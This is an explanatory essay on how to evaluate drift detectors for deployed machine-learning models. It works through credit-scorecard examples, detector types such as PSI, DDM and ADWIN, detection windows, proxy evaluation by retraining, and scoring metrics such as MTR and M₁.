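# Evaluating drift detectors for deployed machine-learning systems

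## What does a drift detector do, and what would count as success?

A machine-learning model applies patterns learned from past data to new cases, and its predictions stay reliable only as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Drift, or shift, is a change over time in the distribution of the data that a deployed model receives. For example, a bank's applicants may get younger, a sensor may age, or fraudsters may find a new trick. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when its input makes no sense, but a model keeps returning predictions in the usual format. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently. A drift detector, or monitor, computes a score from incoming data and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It may monitor the model's inputs, outputs or errors. Evaluating a detector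 means finding out how useful its alarms are.

### From data to alarm

Banks depend heavily on credit scorecards, models that estimate the probability that a customer will default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how banks build and monitor them. A scorecard is typically a logistic regression on attributes such as income or the number of credit cards, and default usually means three missed payments within 12 months. A bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted probability of 5% expects five defaults, but it has to wait a year to count them. In the meantime, it can check whether the people it is scoring now still resemble the people whose records it used to build the model.

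Those original records are the reference data, which come from normal operation and are what the detector compares new data with. Suppose the bank gathers each day's applications into one window. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) breaks the comparison into four stages, much like those in the earlier *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). First, the detector selects the windows to compare. Second, it condenses each into a description, here perhaps the share of applicants in every income bracket. Third, it computes a number for how much the two descriptions differ. Fourth, it puts that number on a common scale, often as a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. The bank gets an alarm if the result crosses the threshold.

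The reference window can stay fixed, grow as data arrive, or slide behind the newest data. A sliding window keeps up with harmless long-term trends, but after a slow change it contains only changed data, so comparing it with the newest data shows nothing unusual.

Du Pisanie and colleagues give a method for setting the threshold that needs no further data. The bank draws many artificial windows from the reference proportions, each as big as the real one, scores them, and sets the threshold at the score that only (say) 5% of them exceed. This treats customers as independent draws from a fixed population. Real applications may come in clumps, around paydays or after an advertisement. An operator who worries about that can instead run the detector on data from a period of normal operation, called calibration data, and set the threshold from those scores.

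An evaluator then needs test data that neither step used and for which she knows when the distribution changed. This is rarely known for real streams, so Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, shuffled real datasets and injected changes at random points. They also tuned each detector on all their datasets except the one they scored it on, since tuning and scoring on the same stream can make a detector look better than it is.

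### What changes, and how fast

Lu and colleagues define drift as a change in the joint distribution P(X, y), where X is the inputs (an applicant's attributes) and y is the label (default or repayment). Since P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y|X), at least one of the two factors must change for drift to occur. If an advertising campaign brings in younger applicants, and a young applicant is as likely to default as before, only P(X) has changed. This is called virtual drift or covariate shift. If interest rates rise and the same kind of applicant now defaults more often, P(y|X) has changed. This is usually called real drift.

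Prior probability shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each label. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines its pure form as a change in P(y) that leaves P(X|y), the distribution of features within each class, unchanged, and adds that P(y|X) may still change. For example, suppose 5% of loan applicants default, and 40% of defaulters but only 10% of the others have several recent credit enquiries. By Bayes' theorem, an applicant with several enquiries defaults with probability (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10), or about 17%. If the default rate doubles to 10% and both classes otherwise stay the same, that probability rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 31%.

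The inputs have also changed, but only slightly. The share of applicants with several enquiries rises from 11.5% to 13%. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) gives the general rule that a change in any one of these distributions changes at least one other. A detector that monitors only the inputs may therefore pick up a change in default risk, though the change in the inputs may be much smaller than the change in risk.

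It is less clear how much harm a change in the inputs alone does. According to Lu and colleagues, it does not move the decision boundary, the line between predicted defaulters and the rest. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, point out that the model may now receive cases that were rare in its training data and be less accurate on them. Both can be right, because the true boundary can stay the same while the model's estimate of it is poor where training examples were few. The terms for types of drift are also hard to apply consistently. In a card-fraud example, Khan and Sadaoui classify holiday spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift, though their own definitions seem to suggest the opposite.

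Drifts also differ in how they unfold over time. Cerqueira and colleagues describe each drift by when it starts and when it is complete. In an abrupt drift, these points coincide, as when a pandemic changes consumer behaviour almost at once. In a gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and a growing share of cases comes from the new one. In Cerqueira and colleagues' simulations, that share rises linearly from zero to one. Many authors use a separate term, incremental drift, for a distribution that passes through intermediate states. In a recurring drift, an old distribution returns, as with holiday spending every December. A bank whose reference data cover only the spring could get an alarm every winter, and whether that alarm is a mistake depends on what the bank wanted to know.

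### Some common detectors

One family of detectors compares distributions and can work without labels. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, such as the shares of old and new applicants below any given income. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare all the attributes at once. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) defines it as the largest difference between the two distributions' averages over a class of functions. A kernel, which measures the similarity of two data points, determines that class. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) explains that two samples from one distribution should have a small MMD, so the test signals a difference when the value exceeds a threshold. With a suitable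 kernel, MMD can detect a change in how age and income vary together even if their individual distributions stay the same, which a separate KS test on each attribute would miss.

Credit departments mostly use the population stability index (PSI). It divides an attribute's values into groups and sums (P − q) × ln(P/q) over the groups, where q is a group's share of the reference data and P is its share of the current data. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

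PSI and the KS test can give sharply different results. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare a reference sample that is 50% male with a new sample of 100,000 customers that is 50.5% male. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which most analysts would treat as firm evidence of change. The PSI is 0.005 × ln(1.01) − 0.005 × ln(0.99), or about 0.0001, a thousandth of the lowest cut-off. Both results are defensible, because the KS test measures how sure one can be that something changed, while the PSI measures how big the change is. With very large samples, the evidence of a change can be strong even when the change is negligible. With small samples, chance alone raises the PSI, and the rule-of-thumb cut-offs are not adjusted for sample size.

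The other family monitors the model's error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the share of wrong predictions, p, and its standard deviation, s, and records their values at the model's best point so far as p_min and s_min. According to *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, part of the documentation for the Python data-stream library scikit-multiflow, DDM gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. Because p covers every case since the last reset, new errors raise it more slowly after a long stable period. Suppose the error rate jumps from 5% to 10%, and s is the usual binomial √(p(1 − p)/n) for n cases. After 1,000 cases at the 5% rate, DDM needs roughly 390 new cases before the average p + s reaches the drift level; after 10,000, it needs about 960.

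ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids that dilution by varying the length of its window. It compares possible splits of the window into an older and a newer part, and signals drift when the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proved bounds on ADWIN's rates of false positives and false negatives. The Page-Hinkley test, which is closely related to the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, adds up how far each new error exceeds the running average, minus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest point.

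Error-rate detectors respond to changes in the model's performance, which is what the operator usually cares about. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, treat drift detection as entirely a matter of performance, because nobody can observe P(y|X) directly and its changes become visible only through a model's mistakes. Hinder and colleagues object that a model's loss is a poor guide to drift in general, since it reflects only the changes that affect that model. For the scorecard, the timing of the labels partly settles the argument, because they arrive after a year and until then the bank has only the inputs and the model's own scores.

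### Onset, alarm and event

Suppose the mix of applicants starts to change on day 10, which is the onset. The detector raises an alarm on day 14, and on day 20 the scorecard's accuracy falls below the bank's limit. That fall is the event the bank wanted to be warned about. The detection delay is the four days from onset to alarm, and the lead time is the six days from alarm to event. The bank will learn of the fall only a year later, when the outcomes of that day's loans are known, but an evaluator working with old records already knows about it.

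A second detector raises its only alarm on day 8.

| | Alarm on day 14 | Alarm on day 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | day 10 | day 10 |
| Event | day 20 | day 20 |
| Detection delay | 14 − 10 = 4 days | none, as nothing had changed yet |
| Days from alarm to event | 20 − 14 = 6 | 20 − 8 = 12 |

The second detector's alarm on day 8 was false, because the data still came from the old distribution. It still looks twice as good on the last line, with 12 days of warning, because that lead time is simply the day of the event minus the day of the alarm. A sound measure would also check whether the alarm came after the onset of drift.

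An onset also need not lead to an event. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two attributes that shift together, one towards higher predicted risk and one towards lower, so the average prediction hardly changes. An alarm would correctly signal a change in the data but might still be useless to a bank that monitors only its overall level of risk.

One of the three things an evaluation has to establish is whether the detector's scores separate changed data from unchanged data, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed window scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, with ties counting half. Some misses are unavoidable because, for any fixed amount of data, some changes are too small to find. Hinder and colleagues accept these misses and concentrate on false alarms, reasoning that very mild drifts tend to do less damage.

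The evaluation must also show whether alarms come after the onset and early enough before the event for somebody to act. It must count false alarms too, and compare that count with a false-alarm budget, the number that operators will tolerate per month or year. Without this count, a detector that raises alarms constantly could appear to have good timing. In the single-author preprint *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran several detectors for 30 simulated days on census data in which nothing changed. With 50 records a day and an alarm threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm every day, so it would have reported a real change on the day it began.

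## What should its alarms be scored against?

To score a detector, an evaluator needs a list of the times when it should have raised an alarm. The list could contain every change in the data distribution, or only the changes that make the model perform worse. The same alarm can count as a hit under one list and a false alarm under the other, so a hit rate or false-alarm rate means little unless the evaluator says which list she used.

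### Any change, or only a harmful one

A crude scorecard might predict default for every applicant whose debts exceed half a year's income, and repayment for everyone else. If 20% of applicants have debts that high, and 90% of them default compared with 10% of the others, the scorecard is correct for 90% of each group. Its accuracy is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 90%.

Now an advertising campaign raises the high-debt share to 50%, but people in each group behave as before. The PSI is 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.2) − 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.42, well above the usual cut-off of 0.25. Accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9, which is still 90%.

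Suppose instead that the mix of applicants stays the same, but interest rates rise and 25% of the low-debt group default. Accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 78%. The PSI is zero because the inputs have the same distribution as before.

| | Campaign | Rate rise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | stays at 90% | falls to 78% |
| PSI monitor | alarm | silence |
| Error-rate monitor | silence | alarm |
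| Right response if any change counts | alarm | alarm |
| Right response if only harm counts | silence | alarm |

If a monitor should raise an alarm for any change, each monitor is right in one of the two cases. If it should raise one only for harmful changes, the error-rate monitor is right in both cases and the PSI monitor in neither.

The campaign was harmless only because the model happened to be equally accurate on both groups. If it had been right about 90% of low-debt applicants but only 70% of high-debt applicants, the same campaign would have lowered its accuracy from 86% to 80%. Harm also depends on what the bank measures. In the original example, accuracy stayed the same, but the share of applicants who would default rose from 26% to 50%, which a lender would surely want to know.

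Counting every change gives an answer that does not depend on any one model, but something in live data is nearly always changing. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* gives the example of a study of fish, in which a statistical test will pick up any consistent change in water temperature, even one too small to affect how the fish behave. A feature that only ever increases, such as a meter reading, has a different distribution in any two windows that do not overlap, so a detector monitoring it could raise alarms constantly and every alarm would count as correct.

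The apparent size of a change also depends on the windows the detector compares. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, describe a variable whose mean climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that compares the first half of that period with the second measures a difference of only about 5. They conclude that drift detection is ill-posed, because an alarm reflects the choice of windows and in practice people usually can't check whether the underlying distribution changed. This objection is strong for real streams with unknown changes, but weaker for test data in which the evaluator made the change, because she can check an alarm whatever windows the detector used.

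Counting only harmful changes requires a definition of harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as harmful once the running risk exceeds R₀ + ε. The running risk is the model's expected loss averaged over every time step since deployment. R₀ is the nominal risk, the expected loss in normal operation, and ε is a tolerance the operator chooses.

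That definition is precise, but the running average responds slowly to a change that follows a long normal period. Suppose a model's error rate is 10%, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and after 100 normal days the error rate jumps to 22%. The running risk after n bad days is (100 × 10 + 22n)/(100 + n), which first exceeds 15% on the 72nd bad day. If the jump had come after only 10 normal days, the running risk would have exceeded 15% on the 8th bad day. An operator who cares about recent performance would do better to define the event on a recent window, such as accuracy over the past month.

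### Late and missing labels

Computing an error rate requires labels. Xu and Klabjan (2020), in *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels*, formalise the usual situation, in which the features of a case arrive at time n and its label at time n + l. The newest error rate an operator can compute therefore describes the model as it was l steps ago, and even a very sensitive error-rate monitor has a detection delay of at least l. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022) note in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* that l can be days or weeks in fraud prevention. For the scorecard, it is a year.

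An evaluator who replays old records should give the detector each label only when it would have arrived in practice. If the labels come immediately, an error-rate monitor will seem to raise alarms a year earlier than it could at any bank. Cerqueira and colleagues assume immediate labels in their benchmark and list this as a limitation.

Xu and Klabjan include the lag in their problem setup and give their detector six signals. Four need no labels, including the model's own uncertainty and the distance between the training features and the current ones. They intend changes in the features as an early indicator of drift. In the scorecard example, such signals could respond to the campaign, but they would miss the rate rise because it changes neither the inputs nor the model's predictions.

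Some labels never arrive. If the bank turns down every applicant for whom the model predicts default, it never learns which of them would have repaid. After the rate rise, it would measure an accuracy of 75%, which covers only the low-debt group, when the true accuracy across all applicants is 78%. Some methods estimate harm without labels, but their guarantees depend on assumptions about how well the model's predicted probabilities match real frequencies. Zhang and colleagues consider those assumptions difficult to validate.

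### Where known drifts come from

Electricity, a popular real-world data stream, has 45,312 half-hourly records over two years, and the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (2013) reports that researchers had used the stream in over 40 drift experiments by January 2013. The stream has no list of when changes occurred, so an evaluator can count a detector's alarms but cannot tell which are right.

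The easiest way to know when drift occurs is to generate the data. In the SEA generator, each record has three numerical features, and the label depends on how the sum of two of them compares with a threshold. A drift changes this labelling rule. The stream-mining software MOA can join any two streams, and MOA's *Tutorial 5* explains that the user sets the position and width of the drift between them. The position is the centre of the change, so with a position of 10,000 and a width of 1,000, the data begin to change at about record 9,500. An evaluator who took 10,000 as the onset would wrongly count an alarm at 9,700 as false.

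Generated drifts need not harm a model either. In the single-author preprint *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, Komorniczak (2026) ran a classifier on data from seven generators and plotted its balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight. Accuracy dropped sharply at each drift with some generators but barely moved with two, Sine and AGRAWAL (which imitates loan approvals). Komorniczak had simulated drift in these two by restarting the generator with a new random seed, which changes the records it produces but perhaps not the rule that labels them. If so, the list of true drifts included changes that never happened, and a detector would have been penalized for correctly raising no alarm.

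Even a well-made synthetic stream is much simpler than real data. A few real datasets have annotated changes. The best known is INSECTS, a set of 11 datasets from an optical sensor that records insects in flight, where the task is to recognise the kind of insect. The researchers varied temperature and humidity under controlled conditions and ordered the records so that the changes fall at known points. Haug and colleagues also point to TüEyeQ, which contains people's results on an IQ test. Its drifts come from switches between blocks of tasks and from rising difficulty within each block.

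Such datasets are rare, and Haug and colleagues describe a fundamental shortage. The annotations record when a known cause changed, such as the temperature around the insects, but may miss other changes. How much each change reduces performance depends on the model under test.

### Injecting drift into real data

Cerqueira and colleagues use a procedure that combines features of generated and annotated data. They shuffle the real records to break up any existing drifts, then pick a drift onset at random, leaving enough data on both sides. In their experiments, the onset falls between 50% and 80% of the way through the data, or between records 22,656 and 36,250 for the Electricity dataset.

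From the onset on, the procedure applies one of four changes.

| Change | What happens to records after the onset | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Class prior | Records of one chosen class drop out at random with a fixed probability | A class becomes rarer |
| Label swap | Every record of one class gets the label of another; the features stay the same | The same input now has a different outcome |
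| Feature permutation | The feature values trade places in a fixed random order | The features change their roles |
| Feature filtering | Records with a chosen feature above its earlier median drop out | A sensor or policy stops recording high values |

Each change can be abrupt or gradual. In a gradual change of width w, a record t steps after the onset has probability t/w of undergoing the change. For Electricity, w is 2,500, so a record 1,000 steps after the onset has a 40% chance.

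The model then processes the stream one record at a time. For each record, it makes a prediction, the detector receives the error (or, for some detectors, the features), and the model learns from the true label. Cerqueira and colleagues repeat this procedure 50 times for each dataset and type of drift, with a new shuffle and onset each time, because a single run might pick an easy class or an unimportant feature.

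This procedure establishes when the data changed, but not when the model got worse. Feature filtering selects records by their inputs alone, so P(y|X) stays the same for the records that remain, and the model may do better or worse on them. All but two of the detectors in the benchmark monitor the model's errors, and such a detector would be penalized for raising no alarm even if the filter had done no damage. The model also keeps learning, so an increase in errors may fade as it adapts, whereas with a fixed scorecard the increase would last until someone replaced the scorecard.

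When a dataset has only two classes, the label swap leaves just one. Electricity's labels are "up" and "down", so turning every "up" into "down" leaves every example labelled "down". That is a much cruder change than a shift in the factors that move electricity prices.

Shuffling gives the evaluator a clean stretch of data before the onset, where any alarm is false because the detector cannot have found a real change that the evaluator did not know about. But it also removes all order in time, as Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge. Figures from Gower-Winter and colleagues give a rough idea of how much order can be lost. On the original Electricity stream, a rule that repeats the last label is right 84.8% of the time, while always choosing the more common label so far is right 57.4% of the time. If the labels came in random order, repeating the last one would be right only about 0.574² +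 0.426² = 51% of the time.

Correlation over time is a common cause of false alarms. Suppose neighbouring values in a stream have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with every further step. The average of a long window then has about three times the variance it would have if the values were independent. A threshold set three standard deviations away by assuming independence is therefore only 1.7 away, and chance alone puts the average above it about 4% of the time instead of 0.1%. Shuffling the stream removes this correlation, but it also mixes December and June values in every window, so the detector is never tested on seasonal changes such as the holidays.

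False-alarm rates measured on shuffled data probably underestimate the rates in deployment. An evaluator could inject the same changes into unshuffled data, but then some alarms raised before an injected change might be responses to real drift. It seems sensible to do both, and to treat a large gap between the two false-alarm rates as a warning about the live system.

### Judging a detector by the retrained model

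Many researchers score a detector without knowing where the drifts are. They replace the current model with a new one each time the detector raises an alarm, then use the accuracy over the whole stream as the detector's score. Cerqueira and colleagues call this proxy evaluation. It works on any labelled stream, including Electricity.

Bifet, who devised ADWIN with Gavaldà, criticised the practice of scoring detectors by classifier accuracy in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). He showed that a "non-change detector", which does not look for change, can improve the classifier's accuracy. Komorniczak summarises the result as showing that rebuilding the classifier after every fixed number of records gave better accuracy than all the drift detectors in the study. Bifet attributes this to temporal dependence. When neighbouring records tend to share a label,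 a model trained on only the latest few will do well, and frequent alarms keep the model limited to recent records whether or not anything has changed.

Gower-Winter and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11 real streams. The figures below are the accuracies of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, which learned from each record after predicting its label.

| | Electricity | INSECTS (abrupt) |
|---|---|---|
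| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 25.0% |
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3% | 53.6% |
| Reset at each DDM alarm | 82.4% | 61.2% |
| Reset at each ADWIN alarm | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| Reset every 60 records | 86.3% | 54.2% |

On Electricity, the blind resets beat both DDM and ADWIN. Two detectors that monitor the inputs beat the resets, but by less than half a percentage point. On INSECTS, where the last label is a poor predictor of the next, the blind resets gained almost nothing and both detectors were well ahead. This contrast fits Bifet's explanation, though part of the gap may come from the choice of 60 records, which is very few for learning to tell six classes apart.

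So the proxy can distinguish a detector from a timer on some streams but not on others. Even where it can, Gower-Winter and colleagues regard the usual inference, that a gain in accuracy shows the detector found drift, as a logical fallacy. Detecting drift may improve accuracy, but accuracy can also improve for other reasons. A reset brings in recent data and discards old data, and either could help even in a stream that never changes.

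Komorniczak tested accuracy as a proxy for detection quality, using streams with known drifts and a "detector" that raised alarms at random. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed drifts, but also with more false alarms and a greater average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift. The design may exaggerate the last two associations, because the initial model had learned from only a single batch of 200 records, so replacing it too early discarded very little. A false alarm that discards years of training data would do more harm.

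When the drifts are known, an evaluator can at least look at accuracy around each one. Haug and colleagues propose measuring the increase in average loss from a window before the drift to a window after it, and the time until the loss returns to its earlier average. They count the loss as recovered at the first time step where it is no higher than that average. If each step is one record, a single correct prediction is enough, so the recovery time makes sense only with fairly large batches or a smoothed loss.

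The proxy is still suitable for some purposes. Xu and Klabjan state that their ultimate goal is to maximise the classifier's accuracy over all incoming data, and many operators would share that goal. For example, an online shop that predicts which products a visitor will click on might get its labels within minutes and retrain automatically at every alarm. The shop wants accurate predictions at a reasonable cost, whether or not the distribution really changed, and the proxy measures accuracy directly.

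For a fair test, the shop should compare a detector that triggers 12 retrainings a year with a monthly schedule, which also retrains 12 times. If the schedule does equally well, the timing of the alarms has no benefit. The shop should also include a rule that repeats the last label, to show how much accuracy comes from temporal dependence alone. If detectors raise alarms at different rates, the comparison should also account for the cost of retraining and obtaining labels.

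The proxy does not suit the scorecard. An alarm on day 14 cannot lead to useful retraining, because the outcomes for the new applicants are not in yet. The bank can instead ask an analyst to look at the new applicants and perhaps tighten the lending rules. To judge whether the alarm was worth the analyst's time, the evaluator has to compare it with a known onset of drift or a known fall in accuracy.

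## Which alarms count as correct?

An evaluator who knows exactly when a stream changed may still not know which alarms were correct. Suppose a test stream of 10,000 records has abrupt drifts at records 3,000 and 7,000, and a detector raises alarms at 1,200, 3,100, 3,250, 5,000, 7,650 and 9,000. Surely the alarm at 1,200 is false and the one at 3,100 is a hit. The alarm at 3,250 might be a second response to the first drift, and the one at 7,650 might be a slow detection or a false alarm that happened to follow a drift. To score the detector, the evaluator needs a rule that matches alarms to drifts.

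### Detection windows

*CD-MOA* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) sets no deadline for detection. It counts the first alarm after a change as true and any further alarm before the next change as false. Under this rule, the example detector has two hits (3,100 and 7,650), four false alarms and no missed drifts. But if its first alarm after record 3,000 had come at 6,999, that would also have counted as detecting the first drift.

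A detection window adds a deadline. In Cerqueira and colleagues' framework, the window runs from d_s − δ_pre to d_e + δ_max, where the drift starts at record d_s and is complete at d_e. The precedence parameter δ_pre is how early an alarm may come, and δ_max is how late. An alarm inside a window is a true positive, an alarm outside every window is a false positive, and a drift with no alarm in its window is a false negative. (One line of the paper has δ_pre where δ_max should be, apparently a misprint.)

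For the abrupt drifts in the example, δ_pre = 0 and δ_max = 500 give windows of 3,000–3,500 and 7,000–7,500, so the alarm at 7,650 counts as false and the detector misses the second drift. With δ_max = 700, the same alarm counts as a hit.

Iovine and colleagues start the window at the onset and close it after a fixed number of records, max_delay. For abrupt drifts, this gives the same window as δ_pre = 0. For gradual drifts the two rules differ, because Cerqueira and colleagues count δ_max from the end of the drift. Their gradual drifts in the Electricity dataset take 2,500 records to complete, and δ_max is also 2,500, so an alarm 4,000 records after the onset is a hit. With a max_delay of 2,500, it would be a false alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues count from the end so that δ_max means the same thing however long the drift takes. This gives detectors more time on slow drifts, which are harder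 to spot, but the model may be making many more mistakes before the drift is complete.

Cerqueira and colleagues include the precedence parameter because an outside event may cause detectable changes before the formal start of a drift. They set it to zero for injected drifts, since nothing changes before the onset. With a positive value, alarms like the false one on day 8 in the scorecard example would count as correct.

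It can make sense to count alarms raised shortly before the recorded drift date as correct when the data is real and the date is uncertain. For example, if a bank records the day an interest-rate rise took effect, but applicants reacted to the announcement a week earlier, the evaluator could accept alarms up to a week early. If she can work out when the drift actually began, as with drifts generated in MOA, she should correct the date instead.

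Software may not apply the window a user expects. *EvaluateDriftDetector*, a documentation page for the Python data-stream library CapyMOA, lists a default of zero for the permitted lead, but a note on the same page describes a window that opens max_delay records before the drift. With a max_delay of 500, an alarm at record 2,900 would be false under the first description and correct under the second. Users can check which applies by scoring a single alarm placed just before a drift.

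### Repeated alarms

Iovine and colleagues sort alarms into three kinds. The first alarm in a drift's window is a true detection, any later alarm in the same window is a repeated alarm, and an alarm outside every window is false. The alarm at 3,250 is therefore a repeated alarm, which counts neither for nor against the detector. They argue that repeated alarms often come from the same period of poor performance, so treating them as false would be unfair.

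Cerqueira and colleagues count every alarm in the window as a true positive. With the 500-record window, the example has two true positives, four false positives and one false negative. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 2/6, or 33%. Recall, true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives, is 2/3, or 67%, even though the detector found only one of the two drifts. They therefore also report episode recall, the share of drifts with at least one alarm in their window, which is 50% in the example.

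Cerqueira and colleagues still use ordinary recall in their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the detector had raised 18 more alarms between records 3,250 and 3,500, precision would be 20/24 and recall 20/21. F1 would rise from 0.44 to 0.89, although the detector would still have missed the second drift. They also tune their detectors to maximise F1, which may favour settings that raise several alarms per drift.

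Under Iovine and colleagues' rule, the 18 extra alarms would not affect the score. That is reasonable if an analyst treats a run of alarms as one incident, but much less reasonable if each alarm triggers an expensive retraining. Provost (2001), in *Activity Monitoring*, had already pointed out that multiple alarms do not all have equal value. An evaluator can report the number of repeated alarms per detected drift alongside the main score.

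Windows can also overlap. If the second drift came at record 3,300, an alarm at 3,400 would fall within 500 records of both drifts. Iovine and colleagues assign it to the earlier drift, so after the alarm at 3,100 it is a repeat, and only an alarm after 3,500 can count for the second drift. Haug and colleagues' formulas count it as correct for both drifts. Their false discovery rate is one minus the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, so if this were the only alarm, the rate would be 1 − 2/1 = −1, which is impossible for a rate. In a test with injected drifts, the easiest solution is to place them far enough apart that their windows don't overlap.

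### Why true negatives are ill-defined

A true negative would be a moment when nothing changed and the detector raised no alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues consider this ill-defined because a stream is continuous and has infinitely many moments without drift. A recorded stream has a finite number of records, but the number of true negatives still depends on how the evaluator divides up time.

In the example, about 9,000 records lie outside the two 500-record windows, and the detector raised false alarms at four of them. If each record counts as a case, the detector correctly raised no alarm in 99.96% of cases. If each block of 500 records counts as a case, the figure is 78%, because four of the 18 blocks without drift contain a false alarm.

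Precision and recall avoid the problem because neither uses true negatives. Provost recommended counting false alarms per unit of time, and Cerqueira and colleagues also report this rate. The example has four false alarms in 10,000 records, or 0.4 per 1,000.

### Older measures

Four older measures are still common, and MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a chapter of the software's handbook, defines the first three. Mean time to detection (MTD) is the average delay from a drift to its detection. The missed-detection rate (MDR) is the share of drifts that the detector misses. Mean time between false alarms (MTFA) is the average gap between one false alarm and the next. Bifet and colleagues combined them into the mean time ratio, for which higher is better:

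MTR = (MTFA / MTD) × (1 − MDR)

With the 500-record window, the false alarms at 1,200, 5,000, 7,650 and 9,000 are 2,600 records apart on average. The one detection took 100 records and half the drifts were missed, so MTR is 2,600/100 × 0.5 = 13. With the 700-record window, the alarm at 7,650 counts as a detection instead of a false alarm. The detector now finds both drifts and has one fewer false alarm, but MTR falls to 3,900/375 × 1 = 10.4 because the slow detection raises the average delay from 100 to 375 records.

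A detector with very rare false alarms can also have a high MTR while missing most drifts. Iovine and colleagues give an example with a naive Bayes classifier on a synthetic stream of gradual drifts. DDM missed about 70% of the drifts and took 2,689 records on average to detect the others, while ADWIN missed about 40% and took 518. But DDM had an MTR of 29.6 and ADWIN only 10.4, because DDM's false alarms were about 238,000 records apart and ADWIN's fewer than 10,000. Haug and colleagues advise caution with MTR because neither time in the ratio is normalised, so its value can vary greatly between datasets.

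The MTR is also undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, because there is no gap between false alarms to measure. In an example for an older evaluator in CapyMOA, ADWIN detects the only drift after 24 records and raises no false alarms, so the software prints the mean time between false alarms as NaN ("not a number"). A worse detector with two false alarms would have an MTR. Dropping the undefined results before averaging over many runs therefore discards some of the best ones.

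Bifet and colleagues measured the mean time between false alarms (MTFA) on separate streams with no drift. This works if the streams are long enough for false alarms to occur. But in their simulations, ADWIN's false alarms came about 5.3 million records apart, and few real datasets are that long.

Komorniczak describes two measures that need no window. D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift, and D2 is the average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm. In the example, D1 is about 1,133 records and D2 is 375. Both use absolute distance, so an alarm 100 records before a drift scores the same as one 100 records after it. A third measure, R, compares the number of alarms with the number of drifts, regardless of timing.

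### Normalised delay and the M₁ score

Newer measures are meant to put results from different streams on a common scale. Cerqueira and colleagues define normalised detection time (NDT) as the mean delay of the detected drifts divided by δ_max, and state that it ranges from 0 for an immediate detection to 1 for a detection at the deadline.

NDT stays between 0 and 1 for abrupt drifts when early alarms do not count. For a gradual drift, they measure the delay from the start of the drift, but the window stays open until δ_max records after its end. A drift that takes w records to complete can therefore have an NDT of up to (w + δ_max)/δ_max. In all seven of their datasets w equals δ_max, so the limit is 2. The alarm 4,000 records into a gradual drift in Electricity would have an NDT of 4,000/2,500 = 1.6. According to CapyMOA's *DriftDetectionMetrics*, NDT can fall outside the 0–1 range for gradual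 drifts, and early detections can make the delay negative. Dividing by w + δ_max would bring the maximum back to 1 if early alarms do not count.

Iovine and colleagues' composite score, M₁, combines detection, false alarms and delay:

M₁ = TDR × (1 − FAR) × (1 − normalised delay)

The true detection rate (TDR) is the number of true detections divided by the number of drifts. The false alarm rate (FAR) is the number of false alarms divided by the number of true and false alarms, excluding repeats, so despite its name it is not a rate per unit of time. The normalised delay is the mean delay divided by max_delay, and it can't exceed 1 because both the delay and the window start at the onset. If the detector finds no drift, the delay is undefined and M₁ is set to zero.

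The table scores the example under both rules.

| | 500-record window | 700-record window |
|---|---|---|
| **Iovine and colleagues** | | |
| True detections | 3,100 | 3,100 and 7,650 |
| Repeated alarms | 3,250 | 3,250 |
| False alarms | 1,200, 5,000, 7,650 and 9,000 | 1,200, 5,000 and 9,000 |
| TDR | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| FAR | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Normalised delay | 100/500 = 0.20 | 375/700 = 0.54 |
| M₁ | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 1 × 0.4 × 0.464 = 0.19 |
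| **Cerqueira and colleagues** | | |
| Precision | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
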